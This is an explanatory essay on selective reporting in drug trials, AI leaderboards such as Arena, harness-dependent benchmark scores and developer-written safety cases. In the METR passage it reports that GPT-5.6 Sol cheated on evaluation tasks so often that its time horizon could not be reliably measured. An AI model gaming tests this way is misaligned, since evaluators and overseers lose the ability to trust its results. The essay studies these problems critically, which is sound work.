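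The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, where the average effect size (the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations) was 0.41, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data. So the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and favourable reporting of the published ones accounts for the remaining 0.04.

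The favourable reporting came from 11 articles that presented a trial as positive although the drug had failed on the main outcome named in advance. They highlighted a better result instead, and nine omitted the original outcome. This again means choosing the best few results from many, but within a single trial. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, at least one will do so 40% of the time.

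Doctors could not have corrected for all this by marking down every drug's published results by the same percentage, because the bias differed from drug to drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, journals had published results for every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) but lacked 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials. The FDA's figures were about 10% below the published ones for fluoxetine and 41% below them for nefazodone.

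Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The published record is equally misleading either way, but requiring companies to write more articles would not help if editors rejected them because they prefer positive results. A public database of results would help in both cases.

### What registration adds

If companies must enter every trial in a public register before it starts, doctors get some of the information the FDA has. They can see how many trials were registered and which results are missing. If the register also records each trial's main outcome, a company can't later replace it with a more favorable one without anyone being able to notice.

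Suppose an effective drug succeeds in half of its trials, about the rate in the FDA's antidepressant data, and a useless drug succeeds in 5%. Suppose also that a company publishes two successes, and doctors count every registered trial without results as a failure.

| Trials in the register | Missing results | Likelihood ratio of the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.6 |

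If eight results are missing, two successes are slight evidence against the drug. Without a register, doctors can't tell the three cases apart. The register must also show which trials have ended, or doctors will mistake unfinished trials for failures.

Registration requirements took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law made reporting results mandatory. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals published all the positive trials and seven of the negative ones (47%) with conclusions that matched the FDA's. For the older drugs, Turner and colleagues put the share of negative trials published this way at 11%.

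The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But the newer drugs also had a smaller effect (0.24 in the FDA's data, 0.29 in the journals), so in relative terms the inflation fell only from 32% to 21%.

Eight of the 30 trials in Turner and colleagues' list have no registry number, so registration was far from complete. The negative trials show a striking pattern when sorted by whether they have a number.

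| Negative trials | In journals as negative | In journals as positive | Not in journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

This is weak evidence that registration caused the improvement. Five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and the trials without a registry number may just be older. The two trials published as positive despite the FDA's judgement, both of desvenlafaxine, had registry numbers. Registration can't prevent a misleading article if nobody compares the article with the register.

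### When a useless drug is worth testing

Registration deals with trials that companies have already decided to run, but that decision depends partly on the approval threshold. Regulators commonly ask for a p-value below 5%. The p-value is the probability that a drug with no benefit would do at least as well as the tested drug did by luck, so a useless drug passes about 5% of the time. On average, a company gains from testing a useless drug if the trial costs less than 5% of the profit from approval. For a $40 million trial, the profit would have to be above $800 million.

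*An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (Tetenov, 2016) and *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, 2022) study how the approval threshold affects which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $40 million, and useless drugs pass 5% of the time and effective ones 80%. Companies have 100 useless drugs and 20 effective ones, and know which are which. If approval is worth $500 million, they test only the effective drugs, because a 5% chance of approval is worth less than the trial costs, and all 16 approvals are correct. If approval is worth $2 billion, they test the useless drugs too, and 5 of the 21 approvals are wrong, even though the test is the same. To keep useless drugs out, the regulator would then need a threshold below 2%.

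The problem is worse if a company can hide a failed trial and run it again, because it then faces the same choice after each failure. If the first trial was worth paying for, so is the next one, and the company continues until the drug passes. The table shows the effect for a useless drug if each trial costs $40 million.

| What the regulator requires | Profit above which the drug is worth testing | Chance of approval if the company tests it |
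|---|---|---|
| one success in one trial | $0.8 billion | 5% |
| one success, with failures hidden | $0.8 billion | 100% |
| two successes in two trials | $16.8 billion | 0.25% |
| two successes, with failures hidden | $1.6 billion | 100% |

The third row assumes that the company stops if the first trial fails, so it spends $42 million on average for a 1-in-400 chance of approval. Requiring two successes is a strong deterrent if the regulator knows how many trials there were. If she doesn't, the company can run another trial after each failure, and requiring a second success only doubles its expected costs. The stricter rule also rejects effective drugs more often, because a drug that passes 80% of its trials passes two in a row only 64% of the time.

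### Letting developers select themselves

If bad developers never apply, the decision maker doesn't need to see anyone's failures. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer design rules around this idea in *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (2021). Developers pay for each test and can keep testing for as long as they like.

Suppose a test costs $10 million, acceptance is worth $100 million to the developer, and good systems pass 60% of tests while bad ones pass 40%. The decision maker accepts any developer who shows five passes, however many tests it failed. A developer with a good system needs 8.3 tests on average, which cost $83 million, so it tests until it has five passes. A developer with a bad system would need 12.5 tests on average, which would cost $125 million, so it never starts. The decision maker therefore accepts every good system and no bad ones. If she had to judge from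 randomly chosen results, she would need about 65 of them to keep the chance of each kind of error below 5%.

The rule still works if the pass rates are 51% and 49%. The expected costs are then $98 million and $102 million, and a good developer needs fewer than ten tests, whereas about 6,800 random results would be needed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, roughly speaking, perfectly accurate rules exist however similar good and bad systems are, and that the number of tests doesn't have to grow as they become more similar.

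In practice, such a rule can fail badly. With pass rates of 51% and 49%, it works only if acceptance is worth between $98 million and $102 million. At $103 million, bad developers test too, and since they continue until they have five passes, she accepts all of them. The rule also requires developers to know whether their systems are good. Even in the easier case, good developers spend $83 million on testing to gain acceptance worth $100 million.

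### Thresholds for real drug markets

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Chen, Hossain and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that first announces a p-value threshold. The company, which knows how effective its drug is, then chooses whether to apply and how large a trial to run. If one drug is worth testing, every more effective drug is too, so companies apply only when their drug's effectiveness is above some minimum. A looser threshold lowers this minimum.

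At one critical threshold, the minimum equals the effectiveness of the existing treatment. A drug no better than it passes with a probability equal to the threshold, whatever the size of the trial, so its company would choose the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is therefore the cost of applying with the smallest trial, divided by the revenue from approval.

Below this critical value, no developer of an inferior drug applies, so the regulator never approves one. Making the threshold stricter would only make her lose effective drugs, so she should never set it below the critical value, whatever the mix of drugs and however much worse she considers one error than the other. Above it, she loses fewer effective drugs but starts to approve inferior ones.

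A regulator who looked only at applicants could miss this. Chen and colleagues show that loosening the threshold can raise the share of effective applicants she rejects. Drugs that are only slightly better than the existing treatment now enter trials and often fail. Under the stricter threshold, their makers didn't apply, so these drugs weren't counted as rejections.

They collected public figures on costs and revenues to compare the theory with practice. The last column of the table is the fixed cost divided by 5%, ignoring the cost per patient.

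| Drugs | Typical fixed cost | Revenue if approved | Revenue at which 5% is the critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $648 million | $1.5–50 billion | $13 billion |
| Cardiovascular | $141 million | $1–10 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Vaccines | $886 million | $6.9–36.9 billion | $17.7 billion |

Chen and colleagues conclude that 5% is about right for a drug with typical revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that would earn only $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so the 5% rule may discourage companies from developing effective drugs for small markets. They suggest loosening the threshold for such drugs or subsidising their trials.

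The agreement with the 5% rule is less impressive than it looks. The figures are rough, the ranges are wide, and a company would count profit rather than revenue. More importantly, the fixed costs include research done before the company knows how well its drug works. By the final trial, the company has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trial itself can deter it. At roughly $130,000 per patient, a trial with 300 patients costs about $40 million, which would put the critical threshold for a $13 billion drug at 0.3% rather than 5%.

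The FDA usually requires two successful trials at the 5% level, or one large trial with a p-value below 0.5%, while the model has a single test. A useless drug passes two independent trials 0.25% of the time, just below the 0.3%. On these numbers, keeping useless drugs out depends on the second trial, which works only if companies can't hide failed trials.

Companies can also spend money to make a weak drug look better. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, find that if manipulation by bad candidates is the main problem, the decision maker should be stricter than the statistics suggest when most candidates are probably bad, and more lenient when most are probably good. Leniency helps in the second case because lowering an already low standard leads bad candidates to manipulate less.

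She can do better still by first asking candidates whether they are good and testing only those who say yes. Suppose a bad candidate could spend 6% of the value of acceptance on manipulation and then pass 10% of the time. Its expected net gain would be 4% of that value, so it would be just as willing to admit that it is bad in return for a 4% chance of acceptance. She would then accept 4% of such candidates instead of 10%. An employer might conceivably use such a lottery, but a drug regulator can hardly approve a drug whose maker admits that it doesn't work.

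### Asking for a second test after good news

*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) shows that a decision maker who can request tests one at a time can do better by asking for more evidence after a good first result than by giving the developer another chance after a bad one.

The model has two periods. A system's quality is good or bad and may change between periods, and the decision maker wants to accept only systems that are good in the second. A test reveals the current quality but costs both sides something. The developer sometimes learns the quality without a test, and it can hide whatever it learns. The decision maker commits in advance to when she will request tests and how she will decide.

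Suppose 70% of systems are good in the first period, and each keeps its quality into the second with probability 80%. Even without a test, the developer learns the quality in 20% of cases. A test costs the developer 0.20 times the value of acceptance and costs the decision maker 0.18 times the value of a correct decision. If developers hid nothing and tested only on request, the decision maker would wait until the second period and request a test only if she had received no result in the first. A first-period result, good or bad, would be reliable enough that a test in the second period would not be worth its cost.

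Developers can exploit this plan by testing in the first period without being asked. If the result is good, the developer reports it and gets the system accepted without a second test, even though one in five of these systems has since become bad. If the result is bad, the developer doesn't report it, ignores the request for a test, and hopes to learn by chance that the system has improved.

The best policy removes the reward for early good news. If the developer first reports a good result or reports nothing, the decision maker requests a second test and accepts only if that result is good. After a bad result, she doesn't request another test because the chance of improvement is too small to justify one. She still accepts if the developer volunteers a good result later.

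| Policy | Correct decisions | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test only after silence, if developers hid nothing | 96.8% | 0.80 |
| Same policy, when developers exploit it | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Second test after good news or silence | 99.0% | 0.94 |

The extra tests cost slightly more than their added accuracy is worth, so she does a little worse than she would under the first policy with honest developers, but much better than she would if developers exploited that policy. If tests were very cheap for both sides, she could request one from everybody in the second period.

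Liver transplants motivated Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's work. In the United States, sicker patients have priority, and transplant centres must update test results every seven days for the sickest patients and after one month, three months or a year for others. Centres may also update sooner, and an earlier study found that they promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it. Requiring the next update sooner after a result that raises priority might reduce this selective reporting.

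A drug doesn't change between trials, and regulators ask for a second trial because the first can succeed by luck. In the model, every test reveals the truth, so its case for repeated testing applies mainly to products that developers revise or whose manufacture varies. The incentive in drug trials is still similar, because a company gains less from running extra trials in private if an early success only leads to another required trial.

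### When the developer has to search for evidence

*Mechanism design for acquisition of stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies a developer that knows its type but not what evidence a search will produce. In the most general procedure, the developer states its type and the decision maker recommends a way of searching. After the search, the developer reports what it found, the decision maker requests a particular piece of that evidence, the developer shows her something, and she decides. She may need to choose at random which piece to request, as in the earlier example with tests A and B.

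Their main result is that two of these steps are unnecessary if Bull and Watson's normality condition holds for every possible outcome of the search. The developer then always has one report that proves as much as all its evidence together. Whatever her goals are, the decision maker can always ask for that report without first hearing what the developer found.

A regulator who used to request part of a report can instead request the complete report and respond to it as she would have responded to that part, as in the proof of the revelation principle. Nobody gains a new way to cheat, because anyone who can produce the complete report could also have produced the part. A regulator who can receive complete reports therefore loses nothing by requesting them, even if companies choose which trials to run. The cost of searching doesn't change this result.

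Ben-Porath and colleagues also give a condition under which the decision maker can say in advance which test each type of developer should take. She can insist on test X instead of test Y if adding random noise to X's results would reproduce Y's without giving any developer a chance it didn't have before. In their example, an employee can demonstrate her ability in various ways, some riskier than others, but the average result can't exceed her true ability. The employer can always ask for the demonstration that shows her ability exactly.

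Suppose abilities from 0 to 100 are equally common and hiring a candidate is worth their ability minus 50. If the employer hires everyone with a result of at least 50, weaker candidates gamble on reaching exactly 50, as Preusser's developers did with the quality of their systems. The employer then gains 8.3 per candidate on average, compared with 12.5 if she could see ability directly. Her best cutoff is 75, which earns her 9.4. She can get the same 9.4 by asking for the demonstration without luck and making the chance of being hired rise in proportion to the result, up to certainty at 75. A candidate with an ability of 40, for example, is hired with probability 40/75, or 53%. Because the chance rises in proportion to the result, nobody gains by taking a risk.

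### What other decision makers can copy

The FDA can demand complete records because companies may not sell a new drug without its approval. A private buyer can also make a complete file a condition of purchase, but she may have no way to discover missing tests. People outside the company know about a drug trial because it involves patients and hospitals, but a company can test a machine or a computer program without anyone else noticing. For such products, a register of tests is reliable only if an outside laboratory runs the tests or the law punishes companies for leaving some out.

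Any buyer who can refuse a product can ask for another test after a good result. She can also compare the cost of testing with the value of acceptance to the developer. If a software test costs $1,000 and acceptance is worth $10 million, testing a bad product is worthwhile for the developer unless it passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. A buyer who runs the tests herself could charge for them. If bad products had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a fee of more than $499,000 per attempt would deter developers from submitting them, but it would also exclude small developers with good products who can't raise the money. The buyer can't charge for attempts if developers can test in private and show her only the successes.

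Full legal access to the evidence protects only the people who can use it. The FDA had the negative antidepressant trials, but doctors were choosing treatments based on journals in which 94% of the antidepressant trials looked positive. A regulator who wants users to make good decisions after approval therefore has to publish the evidence she has seen.

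## AI leaderboards and published benchmark scores

The FDA receives every registered drug trial, but no regulator keeps a similar record of the tests companies run on their AI systems. Buyers mostly compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They find these scores on public leaderboards or in developers' announcements, and developers can influence both.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is one of the best-known leaderboards. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, usually called Elo points after the chess rating. A model that scores d points more than another should beat it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%, and 10 points gives 51%.

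### Private versions of Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested several versions of a model under anonymous names, then published only the version they preferred after seeing the scores. From January to March 2025, Google tested 10 versions this way and Meta tested 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Academic laboratories did not test any versions this way.

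Meta's public entry also differed from the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta had customised the entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer.

To measure the effect of private testing, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.)

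Arena replied that the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, and that its published policy had covered private testing since March 2024. It said that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and argued that private tests benefit everyone by helping developers find their best model. Whether everyone does benefit depends on how much of the winning version's lead is due to quality rather than luck.

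### What a developer gains from the best of K versions

Suppose a developer tests K equally good versions, and each score is the true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. All K noise terms are below xσ with probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If φ is the corresponding density, the best score exceeds the true score on average by e_K σ, where

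e_K = ∫ x K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, noise raises that score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. These figures assume that the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed.

The noise shrinks as votes accumulate. For a model with n votes against equally strong opponents, σ is about 347/√n points, or 291/√n if 30% of the votes are ties that count as half a win. The formula comes close to the published estimates when σ is 291/√n.

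| Source | Versions | Votes per version | Published gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, sample of real votes | 27 | 163 | 45 | 45 |
| Messing, projection | 27 | 3,464 | 10 | 10 |
| Arena's reply | 50 | 3,000 | 11 | 12 |

The first two estimates come from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena votes. The 30% for ties is an assumption chosen to fit the first row, so only the other two rows test the formula. The 45-point gain applies to models with very few votes. A new model typically had 3,464 votes when it joined the leaderboard, and with that many votes the gain falls to about 10 points. Even 10 points can matter near the top, where models' scores are close. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first.

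Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, although the text gives about 50 from testing twenty. To gain 100 points from ten equally good versions, σ would have to be 65, which corresponds to only about 20 votes per version, and Arena collects at least 1,000. Gains that large are therefore possible only if voters prefer some versions to others. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily.

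In that case, part of the gain is real. If the versions' true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the best measured score exceeds the average true score by e_K √(τ² + σ²), and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain lasts when new voters arrive. If τ is 20 and σ is 10, a developer with 27 versions gains 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. Arena is therefore partly right, but a competitor with equally good versions who enters only one will still score 45 points lower on average.

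A lasting lead also shows only that Arena's voters like the model, which may not be what a buyer needs. Private tests give developers more of the voters' questions, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

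### Why the threshold depends on K

Suppose a buyer wants to accept a model only if its true score is above some standard, and wants a model exactly at the standard to have at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Assume that measured scores have a standard error σ of 10 points, which is about right for 1,000 votes. If she knows that the developer chose the highest-scoring of K equally good versions, she sets her threshold xσ above the standard, where Φ(x)^K = 0.95 and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

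| Versions tested | Average gain from choosing the best | Correct threshold above the standard | Chance of acceptance if she assumes one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 5% |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 14% |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 40% |
| 27 | 20 | 29 | 75% |
| 50 | 22 | 31 | 92% |

The threshold rises slowly with K, the number of versions a developer tested, so the correction is easy if the buyer knows K. If she doesn't, no threshold suits every developer. Raising the threshold from 16 to 29 guards against developers who tested 27 versions, but if a developer tested only one version, a good model that is 30 points above the standard then passes with probability 54% instead of 91%. If the buyer keeps the threshold at 16, she accepts three quarters of the models that merely match the standard when their developers tested 27 versions.

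Arena knows how many versions each developer has tested on its site, because every anonymous version has its own label. It could show that number beside the score, but the number would not include tests that developers run elsewhere, for example with AI judges that imitate Arena's voters.

### Fresh votes and other changes at Arena

Arena relies on votes that arrive after the developer has made its choice, instead of publishing K. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) goes further by marking every model that was first tested anonymously as "preliminary", but it doesn't say how many new votes are enough.

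Only the new votes are free of selection. If Arena averages 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, it halves the part of the gain that was due to luck. If it drops the old votes, it removes that part entirely. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that it can drop old votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though the entry gives no reason.

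Other changes address substitution, the problem with Meta's entry. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

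Arena has not adopted the two main proposals, which were to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test multiple versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. They cannot stop a test once the model is public.

### Choosing the test set-up

A developer can also choose its model's harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and manages its memory. Messing reanalysed the results of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, under six harnesses. Some models did better with one harness and some with another, and these differences had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. By the formula for the best of K, a developer that chooses the best of six harnesses for its model gains about 1.27 × 3.5 = 4.4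 points. Adding more tasks would not reduce this gain. When Messing allowed for the choice of harness, the margins of error overlapped for all 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

The harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the benchmark's standard harness, which lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

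ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published both numbers, while OpenAI led with the 99.9% in its announcement. Some news reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The article adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

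OpenAI had made a serious argument for its choice before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do because it did not retain the model's reasoning or condense its conversations. A customer who will use these features has good reason to want the higher score. A customer comparing models from several companies needs scores from a common harness, or from each company's best one. Publishing both results serves both customers, much as asking for results under every setting solved the earlier grading example.

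The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports the three estimates METR published.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
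|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| discard them | 71 hours (margin of error from 13 to 11,400) |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The first is METR's usual rule, but METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A developer free to choose the rule after testing could multiply its model's score by more than twenty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. If the evaluator announces in advance that cheating counts as failure, a developer gains nothing from a model that cheats. The resulting score may understate the model's abilities, though, which is a drawback for anyone assessing how dangerous it could be. OpenAI did not choose the number in this case, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

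### A test for inflated scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that benchmark scores in general are inflated and found no statistically significant evidence. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is an S-shaped function of α_b(C_m − D_b), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the steepness of the curve. If companies train for the benchmarks they advertise, or report scores selectively, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others.

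1. The researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.
2. They put nine benchmarks for which a leading developer had publicly reported a score in one group, and ten for which none had in the other.
3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, with one benchmark included in both to put the estimates on a common scale. They repeated this with different shared benchmarks.
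4. They compared the average gap between the two estimates with the gaps from 100 random divisions of the benchmarks for each shared one.

Capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. At the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, this gap equals about two and a half months of progress (the paper reports a sixth of a year). The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random divisions often produced gaps this large.

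But the test has little power. If random gaps are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies that their standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A true gap of 0.12 would then be statistically significant only about one time in five. Inflation would need to be worth about six to eight months of progress for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is evidence against very large inflation, but the test could easily have missed a modest amount.

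Some inflation would escape this test however much data it used. If every company inflated its scores on a benchmark by the same amount on the capability scale, the method would conclude that the benchmark was easier, because lowering D_b has exactly the same effect as raising every C_m on that benchmark. It can detect only inflation that differs between models. Some of the scores also come from tests run by Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the paper, and developers can't distort those by selective reporting. (Google DeepMind, one of the developers in question, funded the work and employs two of its authors.)

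These results are consistent with the findings about Arena because Ho and colleagues studied accuracy on fixed tasks, whereas the gain from private testing comes from choosing among scores based on votes.

### Rules for the operator

Singh and colleagues suggest a limit such as three private versions at a time. For equally good versions, testing 3 instead of 27 cuts the average gain from 2.00σ to 0.85σ. However, a developer could still test 27 by running nine rounds of three, so the limit should apply to the total before each release. Publishing every score would allow a higher limit, because readers could then see how many versions were tested and correct for that.

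Operators who use AI judges instead of human voters can reduce the noise by averaging over several judges and several wordings of their instructions. Messing projects that with one judge and one wording, the best of 27 versions gains 41 points even after 3,464 votes, because extra votes don't remove the judge's quirks. With three judges and five wordings, the projected gain falls to 7 points, slightly less than the 10 he projects for human voters.

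Another remedy is to stop rewarding small improvements. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Ladder mechanism, which Hardt and Blum proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a developer's first score and updates it only when a later entry beats the displayed score by more than a fixed step. If an entry falls short, the developer learns only that it did not improve enough. This matters most when all developers take the same hidden test, because they could otherwise work out the answers from many small changes in their scores.

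The Ladder would also help with noisy votes. With σ at 10 points and a step of 30, a developer that enters 27 equally good versions gains about 6 points on average instead of 20. However, a real improvement of 10 points would show up only about 8% of the time. The method works only if the first score counts, so developers must not be able to withdraw it and start again.

An operator can also choose how to combine scores from many tasks. Gordienko and colleagues ask how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring its model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages accuracy. It would need 22 if the leaderboard instead averages the share of other models that a model beats on each task. Finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under this second rule, but that offers little protection because a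 developer may find a good enough set in practice.

Researchers have begun to study this choice as a game. Gordienko and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Chen and others in which the designer first fixes the test procedure and competing developers then decide how much to invest in benchmark-specific improvements. The acceptance problem has the same order of moves.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) asks how much weight each item should have in the total score if a developer will direct its work towards the score. In a simple version, improving item j by e_j costs the developer c_j e_j²/2, society values each unit of improvement at w_j, and the measurement has variance σ_j². If the designer gives the item weight v_j, the developer chooses e_j = v_j/c_j. The designer wants to maximise the value of the improvements minus their cost and the burden of risk on the developer, which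 is

w_j v_j/c_j − v_j²/(2c_j) − r v_j² σ_j²/2

for each item, where r measures the developer's dislike of risk. The best weight is therefore

v_j = w_j/(1 + r c_j σ_j²).

Noisy items and items that are hard to improve should count for less than their social value. When the developer can't hide any results, noise is only a burden to it. If the developer could test many versions and publish the best result, it would benefit from noise, which is another reason to give noisy items little weight.

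All this assumes that the designer wants the benchmark to be useful. In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), firms can work to shift the weights towards items that suit them, and they do so more when more depends on the scores and when the design is easier to influence. Arena may face such pressure. According to its *FAQ*, it funds itself by selling evaluations to customers including AI laboratories, so a strict limit on private testing would restrict some of the companies that fund Arena.

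## Deciding on a frontier AI system from its developer's safety evidence

The company that builds a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. The company runs most of the safety tests, commissions some from outsiders, and describes the results in a document called a system card. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. OpenAI says that outside assessments, conducted under terms that cover confidentiality and publication, help inform its release decisions.

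The developer is therefore also the first to decide whether the system is acceptable. Its acceptance rule is its safety framework, a company-wide policy on which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. The company writes this policy and can change it. Regulators, customers and the public have to judge the system from whatever evidence the company gives them, often after release.

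### Safety cases

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring developers to write a safety case for each system. Engineers use this term for a document that explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and backs up each step of the explanation. A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a model that anyone with a free account can use.

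- The objective states how safe the system must be. In the illustration, the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year.
- The argument explains why the system meets the objective, for example because it could not cause such harm even if it tried.
- The evidence supports the argument with test results and reports from outside experts.
- The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running.

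No test could confirm that objective directly. Without a supporting argument, a reviewer would need to see about 30 million years of use with no such event to be 95% confident that the system meets it. The argument has to connect a few months of testing to a claim about very rare disasters, so a reviewer needs to examine it as closely as the evidence.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit argument to make gaps easier to spot. They also like that a developer can use whichever methods suit a new system. The reviewer initially assumes that the system is unsafe, so a developer gains nothing by staying silent.

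Critics say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and add that there is little empirical evidence either way, although practitioners mostly find safety cases effective.

This flexibility also makes a safety case easy to game. A developer that chooses the claims, the tests and the argument can try several combinations and submit the most convincing, much as some articles on antidepressants highlighted whichever outcome had turned out well. A reviewer who sees only the final version can't tell how many other combinations failed.

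Developers have more choice over what safety evidence to show for AI than for older technologies. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and often have no correct answers to test it against. Developers may then argue that the system is no worse than an existing alternative, but they can choose a weak alternative for the comparison.

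Lee and colleagues propose standard templates, a validator that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check the evidence, and a registry of verified safety cases. The templates would leave developers less room to choose a convenient argument. But a registry of verified cases would not show which tests or arguments the developer had abandoned. Developers would have to register their tests before running them, as drug companies do with trials, to make those omissions visible.

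### What developers leave out

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose and found an average score of 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models. No major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the test answers a model was trained on.

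The paper also lists typical claims and what developers leave out when they make them.

| Example of a claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model | the requests, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| Outside testers found no dangerous increase in users' ability to make weapons | the test procedure, its scope and the threshold | the procedure and the reason for the threshold |
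| The model poses little risk to critical infrastructure | the scope, the method and the testers' qualifications | a precise method and access for independent testers |

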